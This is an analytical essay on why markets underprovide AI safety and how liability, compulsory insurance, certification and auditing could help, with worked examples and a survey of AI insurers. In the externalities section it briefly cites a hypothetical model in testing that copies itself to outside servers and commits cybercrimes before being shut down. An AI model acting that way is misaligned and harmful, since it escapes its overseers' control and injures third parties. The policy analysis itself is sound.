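# Market Failures in AI Risk Reduction, and the Policies That Could Make Insurance, Certification and Private Auditing Work

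## How insurance, certification and auditing can reduce risk

Insurers, certifiers and private auditors are paid to judge dangers that other companies create. An insurer collects a fee, called a premium, and in return pays for certain losses. A certifier states in writing that a product or company meets a given standard. An auditor examines a company from outside and reports what it finds. Such businesses helped make fire and electricity less deadly, and some lawyers, economists and AI companies hope they can do something similar for artificial intelligence. This section covers whether private parties with money at stake can make AI safer, and what the law must provide first.

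The law matters because insurers have little reason to prevent AI accidents that don't lead to claims. If an AI system ruins a stranger's credit record and nobody is legally required to compensate the stranger, no claim arises and insurers can ignore the harm.

### From harm to precaution

Insurance can reduce risk when the law makes a company pay for harm caused by an AI system. That company may be the developer, which built the underlying model, or the deployer, which used the model in a product or in its own work. It buys liability insurance to avoid bearing the whole cost itself. The insurer then stands to lose money if the system causes harm, so it charges more to companies that look dangerous and turns some away until they fix the problems. The company adds safeguards because they cost less than paying the higher premium or going without cover.

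Suppose an AI system has a 1 percent chance each year of doing $100 million of harm to outsiders, or an expected harm of $1 million a year. A safeguard that halves this chance would prevent $500,000 of expected harm a year. If it costs $300,000 a year, society would benefit from its use.

The safeguard saves the company money only if the law makes the company pay for the harm. If it does, and the company has enough money to pay, the safeguard saves it an expected $500,000, so it will buy the safeguard even without an insurer. But a company with only $20 million can lose no more than that. Halving the chance of harm is then worth just $100,000 to it, which is less than the safeguard costs. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof because it cannot pay all the damages it could owe, and the part it cannot pay does not deter it.

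Insurance can fix this if two conditions hold. First, the company has to carry cover for the full $100 million. It probably won't do so voluntarily, because a fair premium would be about $1 million and its own expected loss is only $200,000. Second, the insurer has to be able to tell whether the safeguard is in place. If it can, installing the safeguard lowers the premium by about $500,000, so the company installs it. Otherwise the premium is the same either way, and the company would again be wasting money on the safeguard.

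The Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents?* recounts that new US federal rules in the late 1980s required owners of underground fuel tanks, such as gas stations, to show that they could pay for cleaning up leaks and for harm to third parties. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana then set up state programs that subsidized the cost. Because these programs didn't charge each station according to its own risk, owners had little financial reason to prevent leaks. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2009), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, estimated that replacing a state program with private insurance cut the number of leaks by more than 20 percent. In one state that meant over 3,000 fewer leaks in eight years and a benefit of more than $400 million. Private insurers gave owners a financial reason to close or replace leak-prone tanks before they failed.

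Other policies had trouble preventing leaks from the same tanks. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, found that fines after a leak did not deter small firms, which could declare bankruptcy, and that firms ignored orders to manage the risk because regulators could not monitor them all. But fuel tanks are close to an ideal case for insurers, because there are so many of them, thousands have leaked, and a tank's age is easy to find out.

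### What insurance does to care

Buying insurance can also make a company less careful, because somebody else will bear the loss. This effect, called moral hazard, is stronger the more a policy pays out. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists the ways insurers counter it. They use deductibles, which make the customer pay the first part of any loss. They also set each customer's premium individually, monitor behavior, require particular safety practices as a condition of cover, and refuse to pay when a customer has broken the terms, for instance through gross negligence. A few also fund safety research or lobby governments for stricter rules.

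Whether all this leaves the world safer is a matter of subtraction. Trout's term for the answer is the net regulatory effect: the reduction in harm from an insurer's safety work, less the carelessness that the insurance causes. If a company already took the right amount of care before it bought cover, an insurer has nothing to improve and can at best break even. The room for gain lies with companies that were too careless to begin with. Trout thinks AI developers are among them, at least where catastrophes are concerned. (Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in the AI insurance business, which did not fund the research.)

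How much insurance reduces risk depends on what the insurer can observe. A driver's risk depends on how carefully she drives and how far, and distance is much easier to measure than care. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argues that even a crude premium, based only on things like a company's size and how widely it deploys its systems, will discourage excessive use. That seems right, but such a premium gives companies no reason to buy the $300,000 safeguard, because buying it would not lower the premium.

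Insurers that can't tell how risky each customer is also face adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers are the most eager to buy. Suppose half of an insurer's customers cost it an average of $1 million a year and the other half cost it $200,000, but it can't tell them apart. It has to charge everyone about $600,000. The safer companies find this a bad deal and leave, which raises the average cost of those who remain, until the premium is near $1 million and only the riskier companies are still insured.

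An insurer can also cut its claims without cutting harm, because spending on lawyers sometimes saves it more than spending on engineers. Trout reports that after some cyberattacks, insurers supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, for fear of creating evidence against it. This reduced the insurer's legal risk, but the company learned less about how to avoid another attack.

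How much a company gains by hiding evidence of carelessness depends on the liability rule. Under negligence, the victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, so hiding the evidence gains it much less. Operators of nuclear power plants already face roughly this kind of liability. Trout wants it for AI catastrophes too, arguing that insurers would then spend their effort on the technology rather than on working out who can be blamed. Trout's precedent is workers' compensation. American laws of the 1910s made employers responsible for injuries at work, insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. The case is suggestive but not clear-cut, because the fall Trout cites starts more than a decade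 after the laws, and machinery was changing throughout.

Some legal scholars would have the law do very little beyond this. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue describe fields in which the law is reduced to simple rules about who is liable, and insurers, who have better information, do most of the regulating.

### Standards, audits and certificates

An insurer that cannot check a safeguard itself can rely on someone who has. People often confuse the standards, audits and certificates involved in such checks. A technical standard is a document that sets out requirements. In an audit, an independent outsider examines whether a company's accounts, operations or products meet the standard or the law. A certificate is an independent body's written assurance that they do. An audit may instead end in a list of faults. The International Organization for Standardization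 (ISO) publishes a large share of the world's standards but does not certify anyone, and its *Conformity assessment* directs companies to outside certification bodies.

Electrical safety testing grew out of an insurance problem. In 1892 the companies due to insure the Chicago world's fair considered refusing cover because miles of untried wiring ran through buildings made of jute and plaster. Local insurers brought in William Merrill, a young electrical engineer who worked as an inspector for Boston's fire insurers. The companies wrote the policies partly because Merrill had inspected the wiring and exhibits. By 1894 he was running a testing laboratory in Chicago, backed by fire insurers and some electrical manufacturers, that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). According to its authorized history, *Engineering Progress* (2016), in 1906 UL began to label products that met its standards,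 and it sent inspectors to factories as well as testing samples. Manufacturers paid whether or not their products passed, and only about half did.

The comparison between fire insurance and AI insurance is imperfect. Much of the cost of a burned building falls on its owner, so owners wanted fire insurance even without legal liability. AI can harm people who have no dealings with the company responsible, and the company will not insure against that harm unless liability law makes it pay.

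In its first official report, in March 1894, Underwriters Laboratories confirmed that a brand of asbestos paper was fireproof but rejected the maker's claim that it was nonabsorbent. The laboratory and other fire experts of the period later helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools. The fire tests were sound, but a certificate covers only what its standard requires, and these tests did not measure what asbestos dust does to lungs.

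For AI, audits and certificates matter most obviously to buyers, who mostly cannot inspect a model themselves and have reason to distrust a seller's own figures. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, cite a catalog of 43 "questionable research practices" that can make an AI system look better than it is. Large customers can also demand insurance as well as paperwork. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, describe smaller AI vendors that need insurance to win contracts from big companies and must adopt the insurer's safeguards to get it. Here the customer's demand does the work that liability would otherwise have to do. (All three writers have ties to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so this is also a sales pitch.)

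In court, an audit matters mainly in negligence cases. If a company followed a recognized standard and passed an independent audit, that is evidence, though not proof, that it took reasonable care. If it failed an audit and carried on anyway, the plaintiff can use the failure as evidence against it. Under strict liability, where reasonable care is not a defense, an audit does little to settle whether the company must pay. An insurer can still use the audit to check whether the company has installed the safeguards it claims to have, and charge a lower premium if it has. This assumes that the auditor is strict even though the company being audited pays for the audit.

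### Three ways to write a rule

Governments can also regulate AI directly, and the way they write the rules decides how much they leave to companies and private checkers. China's safety standard for generative AI, which Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, describe, contains two different kinds of rule. It requires developers to keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords. That is prescriptive regulation, which states the technical measure a firm must take. The standard also requires a model to refuse at least 95 percent of the test questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer. That is outcome-based regulation: the rule fixes the result, and the developer may reach it however it likes. (The developer also has to assemble the question banks, with at least 500 questions of each sort, so the "outcome" is a score on a test and some way from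 harm prevented in the world.)

Management-based regulation requires a firm to identify its own risks, plan how to control them, and document what it does, without prescribing specific measures or results. Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act takes this approach. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect, providers will have to look for foreseeable risks, including those from misuse, keep watching for new ones after launch, and act on what they find. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that this suits AI better than prescriptive rules, because AI systems vary too much and change too quickly for a regulator to specify the right measures in advance. They point to food safety, where illnesses fell after regulators required firms to plan for hazards.

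The weakness of management-based regulation is that a company's plan can be thorough and still aim at the wrong thing. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) saw promise in the approach where firms vary and results are hard to monitor, but noted that it is unclear what "good management" means. ISO/IEC 42001, ISO's standard for AI management systems, has the same problem. Under it, a business sets objectives such as fairness, assesses impacts and keeps records, but Hadfield and Clark point out that the standard leaves all the technical detail to the business. A certificate under such a standard is evidence about a company's procedures, so an insurer needs more evidence to estimate how often the company's AI system will go wrong.

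People who accept most of this still disagree about what governments should do. Some would let the market grow. Tomei and colleagues come closest to that view, though they do not claim that markets alone can protect the public. Others would impose liability and compulsory insurance, which Trout favors if AI companies fail to set up a jointly owned insurer. Hadfield and Clark would have governments license private verifiers, set the results those verifiers must achieve, and require AI companies to buy their services. Others would rely on direct public rules. They can cite the legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in a way that makes companies safer.

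## Why markets provide too little AI safety

A market failure occurs when private incentives lead to a worse result for society than was possible. In AI, this typically means that a company turns down a precaution that would have prevented more harm than it cost. Companies do this for several reasons, and a law that addresses one of them may do nothing about the others. For instance, making a developer pay for the harm it causes gives it little reason to fund research that its rivals will copy.

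Most of the theory comes from older industries. Trout looked for each market failure in the AI industry and found some much easier to spot than others.

### Harm to third parties

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. The legal scholar Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, considers externalities the primary market failure in AI. Developers and their customers get most of the benefit of more capable systems, while most of the risk falls on people who had no say. The stranger with the ruined credit record is a small example. Trout describes a larger one, in which a model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The victims were never customers, so they could not have protected themselves by choosing a more careful supplier.

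Markets protect customers better than outsiders. If a chatbot keeps inventing facts, people stop paying for it, so the developer has a commercial reason to fix it whether or not anyone sues. Trout therefore expects liability and liability insurance to matter much less for accidents that hurt customers than for accidents that hurt outsiders, where nearly all of the developer's incentive has to come from the law.

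Weil lists harms that liability will probably never cover. Lawsuits are unlikely if AI systems spread misinformation or interfere with an election. If a leading developer publishes details of how it trained a model, slower rivals may catch up and push the leaders to hurry, but no court could sensibly make the first company pay for the harm that follows. Governments have legal immunity for much of what they might do with AI. And if one country adopts strict liability, developers can move abroad, where that country's courts may struggle to collect damages from them.

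Poor measurement makes it even harder to address AI risk through law. A court has to decide how much care was reasonable and whether more of it would have prevented the accident, and a government that wants to tax a risk needs some idea of its size. Tomei and colleagues put measurement at the center of the problem, describing the market failure in AI as a failure to measure and reduce AI's private costs and to price its externalities.

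Tomei and colleagues value an AI project, from the investing company's point of view, as E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is how widely the return could vary, and λ is how much the company dislikes uncertainty. Better measurement would help the company estimate E(X) and σ(X), but both describe the company's own returns. Harm to outsiders affects them only if somebody makes the company pay for it.

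### Developers that cannot pay

Even a perfect liability law won't fully deter a judgment-proof company, meaning one that can't pay for all the harm it might cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) worked out the theory and noted that a bad enough accident can exhaust the assets of large companies as well as small ones.

Suppose an AI developer has $10 billion and a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss to other people. A $100 million precaution would cut that chance to 0.5 percent, preventing $500 million of expected harm. But the developer can't lose more than its $10 billion, so halving the chance is worth only $50 million to it. It therefore declines the precaution, even though it knows the odds and is legally responsible for the entire loss.

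Under strict liability, the precaution is worth buying only for a developer with at least $20 billion. A negligence rule works better here, as Shavell proves more generally. If courts treat the precaution as reasonable care, a developer that takes it owes nothing when an accident happens. The precaution then saves the developer the full $100 million it stood to lose on average, so any developer with more than $10 billion will buy it.

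This counts against Trout's view that AI catastrophes call for strict liability. But the advantage of negligence disappears if developers can't predict which precautions a court will expect, and there is little settled practice in AI. Negligence also gives a careful company no financial reason to ask whether it should be doing something so dangerous at all, because the company pays nothing for the accidents that happen anyway. Strict liability has the same problem when a company has too few assets to cover the harm it could cause. Shavell's example is an electric utility that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of harm, partly because it has only $100 million to lose.

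The developer will not want full insurance either, because nine-tenths of the premium would pay for losses it could otherwise leave to the victims. In Shavell's model, a company that is indifferent to risk buys no insurance, and a company that dislikes risk buys insurance only if its assets are above a certain level.

Requiring the developer to insure helps if the insurer can see whether the precaution is in place. If the insurer can't, compulsory cover makes things worse, because the developer no longer has its own $10 billion at stake and the precaution's value to it drops from $50 million to nothing. Whether compulsory insurance, the most obvious remedy, helps or backfires therefore depends on how hard AI risk is to measure. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) reaches the same result and adds that such requirements can shut out companies with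 few assets whose work was worth doing.

Trout examines whether AI developers are in this position by asking if they could survive a $20 billion liability, which is about the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, since each has hundreds of billions of dollars in assets. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't, because most of what they own is software and know-how, which is hard to sell in a bankruptcy, and their staff can leave.

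In 2025, Trout was less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic, because their investors might either put in more money after a disaster or withdraw. Trout put Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $2 billion at the time. Revenue at both companies was growing very fast, so the answer may be different now.

Trout was surprised to conclude that judgment-proofness is not the industry's main problem, because earlier papers by Trout and by Weil had treated it as the main problem. The conclusion seems right for the richest developers and for losses up to about $20 billion. But that is the limit of what insurers can pay, and AI could do more damage. In a later article, Trout puts the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States at roughly $16 trillion. If an AI system helped someone start a pandemic on that scale, even Alphabet could not pay for all the damage.

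Some developers may still be more careful than their assets suggest, because bankruptcy would also cost the owners their future profits. If investors value the $10 billion developer at $100 billion, and an accident would destroy all of that value, the precaution is worth $500 million to the owners and they will want it. This matters in AI because many companies have few assets and very high valuations.

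The wish to survive can also make a company less careful. In a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, which Trout draws on, a company that is more likely to fail because it runs out of money than because of a lawsuit will spend less on precautions, and may take even less care than its small assets would predict. Trout thinks many AI start-ups were in this position in 2025, since they were losing money fast and had promised their investors rapid growth. Studies of other industries fit this pattern, finding that companies with thin operating margins tend to have less safe products or more workplace injuries, although a shortage of cash alone could also explain that.

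(There is one more wrinkle. Money that a company spends on precautions is money that victims can't collect later, which makes precautions slightly cheaper for a company that might go bankrupt. For rare disasters the effect is tiny. In the example, it takes about half a million dollars off the $100 million.)

A rich company can also make itself judgment-proof on purpose by putting its riskiest work into a subsidiary that owns very little. Courts sometimes hold the parent company liable anyway, and Shavell lists this as one possible remedy.

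### Safety that buyers cannot see

Accidents that hurt customers should be easier for markets to prevent, because customers can switch to safer products if they know which ones are safe. Often they face an information asymmetry, in which the seller knows something important about the product that the customer cannot check.

The classic account is Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), which uses the example of second-hand cars. An owner knows whether the car is good and a buyer does not, so good and bad cars sell for the same price, and owners of good cars keep them.

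In Akerlof's simplest model, this destroys the market completely. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and every car is worth one and a half times as much to buyers as to its owner. At a price p, owners sell only if their cars are worth less than p to them, so the average quality on offer is p/2. Buyers value such a car at three-quarters of p, so they refuse to pay p. This is true at every price, so nobody trades, although trade could benefit both sides.

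Suppose that a safe AI product costs 80 to make and is worth 100 to a buyer, while an unsafe one costs 30 and is worth 40. If buyers could tell them apart, both would sell, and each safe sale would create 20 of value. But if half the products are unsafe and buyers can't tell which, they will offer at most the average value of 70. The makers of safe products can't cover their costs at that price, so they leave. Only unsafe products remain, and once buyers realize this, they offer no more than 40.

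With these numbers, safe products stay on the market only if they make up at least two-thirds of it, because below that share the average product is worth less than the 80 it costs to make a safe one. Even then, any seller of safe products could cut its costs from 80 to 30 by switching to unsafe ones, and buyers would go on paying the same price. If one seller in a hundred switched from unsafe to safe, it would spend an extra 50, but buyers would be willing to pay each seller only 0.6 more. As Akerlof puts it, the returns to good quality go mainly to the whole group of sellers rather than to the one that provides it.

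Markets have ways of coping with this. Akerlof mentions guarantees, which shift the risk to the seller; brand names, which let disappointed buyers punish the seller; and licenses. All three exist in AI or are on the way. Tomei and colleagues report that some AI vendors have resorted to unlimited indemnities, promises to cover a customer's losses, to keep up their sales. Trout points to insurers that now sell cover for AI failures, and to benchmarks and reviews that help consumers see which chatbots make things up. Trout thinks new laws for ordinary product accidents are hard to justify while this market is growing.

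That is persuasive for errors that show up quickly, but less so for harms that users don't notice, and Trout makes exceptions for the misuse of personal data and for chatbots that gradually reinforce a user's delusions. Customers also can't rely on reviews to warn them about a failure that happens once in ten thousand deployments. A guarantee against a rare disaster is worth only as much as the seller could pay.

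With AI, unlike with used cars, the developer may not know how safe the product is either. This helps trade, because in Akerlof's model sales resume when both sides have the same information, even if it is only a shared guess. But it doesn't encourage safety, because if nobody can tell a safe product from an unsafe one, nobody will pay extra for the safe one, and a developer that spends 50 more to make it gets nothing back. A certificate would help only if the certifier could measure safety in ways the developer can't.

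Even perfectly informed buyers protect only themselves. If an unsafe product is cheaper or more useful and the harm falls on strangers, a buyer who knows all this may well choose it.

### Safety research that rivals can copy

Safety research is what economists call a public good. As Weil explains, one company can use an idea without leaving less of it for others, and an idea is hard to keep secret once it is in use. Markets generally provide too little of such goods.

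Suppose a new safety technique would cost $60 million to develop and would save each of five developers $25 million in accident losses. The total saving would be $125 million, so somebody should develop it. But whichever developer did so would lose a net $35 million while its four rivals gained $25 million each, so each would rather wait for another to develop it.

Once a safety technique exists, society is best off if every developer copies it, so strict secrecy would be a bad solution even if it made the research profitable. The problem is that nobody is willing to pay for the research first. Trout adds that research costs come up front and don't depend on how many products a company sells, so the more companies share the market, the fewer sales each has to recover those costs.

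Some safety research is profitable. Developers have put a lot of work into training models on human feedback, for example, which makes the models both better behaved and better products. Underinvestment is worse in exploratory work, such as the search for new ways to build AI with provable safety guarantees. Trout suspects that companies neglect such work, and cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues (2024) in which 70 percent of machine learning researchers said that AI safety research deserved more or much more priority. When the question listed biased AI decisions among the examples of safety research, the combined share stayed the same but fewer people chose "much more." Trout takes this to mean that catastrophic risks are especially neglected. The wording of one survey question is weak evidence for that, and a survey of opinions can't measure how much developers underspend.

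Weil suggests prizes, public subsidies and philanthropy. Another approach is to find an organization large enough to collect most of the benefit. Trout gives the example of fire insurance. When one homeowner makes a house fire-resistant, the neighbors are safer too, but the homeowner gains nothing from their added safety. An insurer that covers the whole street does gain, because it pays fewer claims.

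American car insurers have acted on this logic by jointly funding an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in a crash. Trout concedes that such cooperation is the exception. Insurers also would not pay for a completely new way of building AI if it were unrelated to the products they already cover.

Prizes and joint research both need some way to recognize success. If nobody can measure how much a technique lowers the chance of a catastrophe, a government can't tell which entry deserves the prize, and an insurer can't tell whether its research budget is reducing its claims.

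### A reputation that rivals share

An accident at one company can hurt all its competitors. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the public and regulators turned against the whole American nuclear industry, including operators that had done nothing wrong. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all of its reactors for several years. Trout expects that a similarly notorious AI disaster would harm the AI industry in much the same way.

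A developer that makes up a fifth of the industry would bear roughly a fifth of this damage, and its rivals would bear the rest. So it will spend less on preventing such an accident than would be best for the industry as a whole. Still, a fifth of a very large loss is a good reason to be careful, and that reason is strongest for the biggest developers.

This problem also comes from hidden quality. When the public can't tell careful developers from careless ones, it judges the whole industry by its worst member, so one developer's accident damages the reputation of the careful ones too.

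Nuclear operators realized that they were "hostages of each other," a phrase Trout borrows from the industry's historian, Joseph Rees. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, the case began to reveal damning facts about both companies, and other plant owners pressed them to settle before the public heard more. But the operators also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and grades the companies that run them. The institute once got a company's top executives fired by passing damaging information to the federal regulator. The industry's jointly owned insurer accepts only members of the institute and uses the inspections to help set premiums.

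Trout considers the nuclear institute an unusually successful case of self-regulation. It was formed only after a serious accident, even though operators already had liability insurance from an ordinary insurer, and it is backed by a regulator that can revoke licenses. AI developers have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout thinks it is still very far from resembling the nuclear institute. The developers compete fiercely, and antitrust law makes them wary of agreeing on anything.

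Good intentions alone would not solve this problem. Suppose ten well-meaning developers each build the same dangerous system, and each has a 5 percent chance of mistakenly concluding that it is safe to release. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 40 percent. If the risk is harder to measure and each has a 10 percent chance of getting it wrong, the chance of a release rises to 65 percent. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, because any developer can release the system alone, so the outcome depends on whoever underestimates the risk most.

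### Racing for market share

AI developers are competing for a market they expect to be enormous. Trout estimates that in 2025 investors valued OpenAI at about 75 times its latest annual revenue and xAI at about 800 times. These valuations make sense only if each company captures a large part of a much bigger market, so falling behind competitors could cost a developer a great deal of money.

If two competing developers each spend another three months on safety tests, neither gains on the other, but if only one does, the other takes its customers. Each will therefore skip the tests if it values those customers more than the harm it expects to pay for, although both might prefer that they both test.

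Competition can also lead companies to invest in safety, perhaps even too much, when their products are similar and customers can see how safe they are. A developer that stopped its models from inventing facts, for example, would win a lot of business. Evidence from other industries on the effect of competition is mixed. Trout cites one study that found more investment in pollution control in industries dominated by fewer companies, and later work that contradicts it.

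Markets encourage developers to provide safety that helps sell the product, and precautions against rare catastrophes mostly don't. Trout's evidence that developers neglect these precautions consists largely of press reports from 2024 and 2025. Developers reportedly rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities, or ran them after releasing the model, and OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for keeping future superhuman systems under control. These reports show haste at particular companies, but not how much safer a slower pace would have been.

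Competing companies neglect safety even more because risk is hard to measure. A company can track its revenue every month but not the catastrophes its tests prevented. Managers who stay in a job for only a few years have little reason to worry about an accident that might happen in twenty years. People also tend to treat very small probabilities as zero, and Trout expects this tendency to be stronger at young companies whose founders are confident and optimistic.

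Such mistakes can do as much damage as a lack of money. A developer with unlimited funds would decline the $100 million precaution, just as the developer with $10 billion did, if it believed the chance of disaster was 0.1 percent when it was really 1 percent. It would think that halving the chance was worth only $50 million. Racing makes such mistakes more likely to matter, because the company most willing to push ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. Companies soon learn from common accidents, but catastrophes are rare, so they may learn too late.

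Some people who run AI companies say openly that the technology could be catastrophic. They also tend to believe that whoever first builds AI as capable as humans will shape the future of humanity. Somebody who believes both things can easily decide that the responsible course is to try to build it first rather than hold back.

### Expected bailouts

Companies know that governments step in after a big enough disaster, and a company that expects help has less reason to prevent one. Economists sometimes call this loss of caution "charity hazard," and it is a familiar explanation of why banks took such large risks before the 2008 financial crisis. If the developer with $10 billion expects a rescue to save half of its assets, the precaution is worth only $25 million to it.

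For this to happen in AI, according to Trout, the disaster must be large enough to force the government to act, and the industry must be too important for the government to let it fail. Trout thinks the first condition holds as long as nobody can rule out the catastrophes that experts warn about. Trout also thinks the second is closer to being met, since American administrations of both parties have increasingly treated AI as vital to the economy and national security.

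Help can take forms other than a bailout, such as emergency services, relief for victims, or generous loans and contracts afterwards. It may also be modest. Trout looked briefly at the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill and found that the companies responsible relied on the government's emergency response but got little charity.

Trout treats a harsh crackdown and a generous rescue as partly exclusive, since an AI company that fears the first after an accident presumably doesn't expect the second. That may be right, but banks got both after 2008. For AI, this failure remains the most speculative of those discussed here because no developer has yet caused a disaster large enough to test it.

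A government could in principle charge companies in advance for the protection it will give them. To encourage precautions, it would have to charge riskier companies more, which again requires somebody to measure the risk. The American schemes for terrorism and nuclear accidents charged roughly flat rates, so a company did not pay less for being safer.

### What better data would fix

If everyone knew the exact probability of every AI accident, buyers could tell safe products from unsafe ones, and the makers of safe products would stay in business. Insurers could charge each customer according to its own risk. Overconfident founders would know how risky their products were, and careful developers would be much less likely to take the blame for careless ones.

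The developer with $10 billion would still turn down the precaution, because it already knew the odds. Strangers harmed by a company would still have no way to make it pay unless the law provided one. Rivals would still copy each other's research, a developer that paused for tests would still lose customers, and governments would still rescue important companies.

Experience may remove some of the barriers on its own. Insurers often complain that they have no record of past AI losses, but Trout replies that this is true of every new risk. Gathering evidence about AI is also cheaper than it was for nuclear power, because testers can attack a running system to see how it fails. Insurers have made similar progress with cyberattacks. They used to rely on long annual questionnaires, but now they scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on some basic protections to require.

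Trout worries more about how fast AI changes, and with good reason. Data on last year's models may be a poor guide to this year's, so insurers could collect claims data for decades and still be behind. For catastrophes, there may never be enough cases to learn from. Whether insurers can price AI risk despite this depends as much on the technology as on the market.

Giving insurers and auditors time to gain experience is therefore reasonable only if the problem is that nobody knows enough yet. Waiting does nothing about the other failures, because a company that understands its risks perfectly may still find it profitable to impose them on other people. The table lists the kinds of remedy each failure needs.

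| Failure | Why markets do not correct it | Type of repair |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to third parties | The victims are not customers, so they cannot take their business elsewhere | Liability, taxes on risk, or direct safety rules |
| Judgment-proofness | A company cannot lose more than it has | Compulsory insurance, minimum assets, liability for parent companies, or direct safety rules |
| Hidden quality | Buyers will not pay extra for safety they cannot see | Disclosure, guarantees, certification or licensing |
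| Safety research that rivals can copy | The company that pays for the research gets only part of the benefit | Subsidies, prizes or joint funding |
| Shared reputation | Most of the damage from one company's accident falls on its rivals | Industry self-policing with a regulator behind it, or a jointly owned insurer |
| Racing for market share | A company that slows down alone loses customers | Minimum standards that bind every competitor |
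| Expected bailouts | Governments cannot credibly promise to refuse help | Charges in advance that rise with a company's risk |

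## The case for letting AI insurance and auditing grow without new law

Most of the repairs in the table need a legislature, and legislatures are slow and sometimes get things wrong. The case for waiting starts from existing law, under which courts can hold a company responsible for what its AI system does without any statute about AI. Air Canada, for example, had to honor a discount that its customer service chatbot had invented, as PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* recounts. The risk of losing such a case gives companies a reason to buy insurance and insurers a reason to sell it.

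The law professors Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* that fears about whether insurers can cover AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that policies companies already hold cover AI liability without mentioning it. Insurers have also begun to sell small amounts of "affirmative" cover, which names the AI losses it pays for. Abraham and Sharkey expect this business to grow like cyber insurance, which started just as small and is now, by their figure, a $16.6 billion business in the United States alone.

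They also want courts to consider AI liability one category at a time. Whether insurers can cover injuries caused by an AI-controlled machine has little to do with whether they can cover libel by a chatbot. A judge who worries that one kind of claim is uninsurable therefore has no reason to hold back on the others.

Trout describes how start-ups compete for customers who still want cover when large insurers exclude AI losses. These start-ups include Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC).

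Shavell's warning that compulsory insurance can backfire is another reason not to rush to require it. If insurers are still learning how to check AI safeguards, it may be better for them to learn first with customers who buy insurance voluntarily.

### Cover that companies have by accident

A standard business insurance policy covers a type of harm, such as an injury or a professional mistake. If the policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer may have to pay for that harm even when an AI system was involved. This is called silent cover, and most AI insurance today takes this form.

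Silent cover is spread across many kinds of policy. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives several examples. If a lawyer relies on a court case a chatbot made up, the claim looks like professional negligence. If an attacker plants false documents in the sources a company's AI system searches, the loss looks like a cyberattack. A fake video of an executive ordering a payment looks like fraud, which a crime policy might cover. In each case the insurer and the customer can argue about whether AI caused the loss, was only the tool, or was part of the background.

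Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* cites an estimate that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI risk is silent. That figure must be rough, because insurers that never asked their customers about AI can't know how much AI risk they have taken on. The article also cites a 2026 survey by the insurance broker Gallagher, in which one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already suffered AI-linked losses. Gallagher has an interest in the answer because brokers earn money by arranging insurance.

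Abraham and Sharkey were therefore right about the market they described. But a draft of their essay dates from November 2025, two months before the first standard AI exclusions became available to insurers.

A bigger problem with using silent cover as evidence for their side is that, although it pays victims, its price doesn't depend on how a company uses AI. So a company with silent cover for the whole loss has no financial reason to buy the $300,000 safeguard. Society would be better off if the company had no insurance, provided it could pay for the harm from its own funds.

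An exclusion can make a rich company safer, because the company must again bear its own losses. For a company with few assets, an exclusion mostly leaves victims unpaid. The effect of ending silent cover on safety depends on which kind of company loses it and whether something better replaces it.

### What the specialists sell

Munich Re, a large German company that mainly insures other insurers, has sold cover for AI performance since 2018. Its main concern is model drift, in which a model gets worse because the world no longer resembles the data it learned from. This kind of performance guarantee pays when a measured result falls below an agreed level. For example, if a lender's screening tool is guaranteed to catch 95 percent of fraudulent applications but later catches only 90 percent, the insurer pays for the extra fraud, and nobody has to prove negligence.

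Most of the other products are newer. Armilla launched its cover in April 2025 with backing from Lloyd's of London, a market where insurers share unusual risks, and AIUC started selling in public that July. CFC, a British specialist, added explicit AI wording to seven kinds of policy in June 2026, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington.)

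*The coverage gap*, from the newsletter aicentral, describes two products for more ordinary risks. HSB, part of Munich Re, expects claims such as water damage after a chatbot writes a bad installation guide for an appliance. QBE, an Australian insurer, covers fines under the European Union's AI Act, but only for customers that can show they comply with the Act's governance rules.

The table shows how differently these insurers define the loss they will pay for.

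| Insurer | Main losses covered, according to public descriptions |
|---|---|
| Munich Re | A model's performance falls below an agreed level |
| Armilla | Invented facts and other model errors that lead to claims |
| CFC | Intellectual property claims and errors in technology services |
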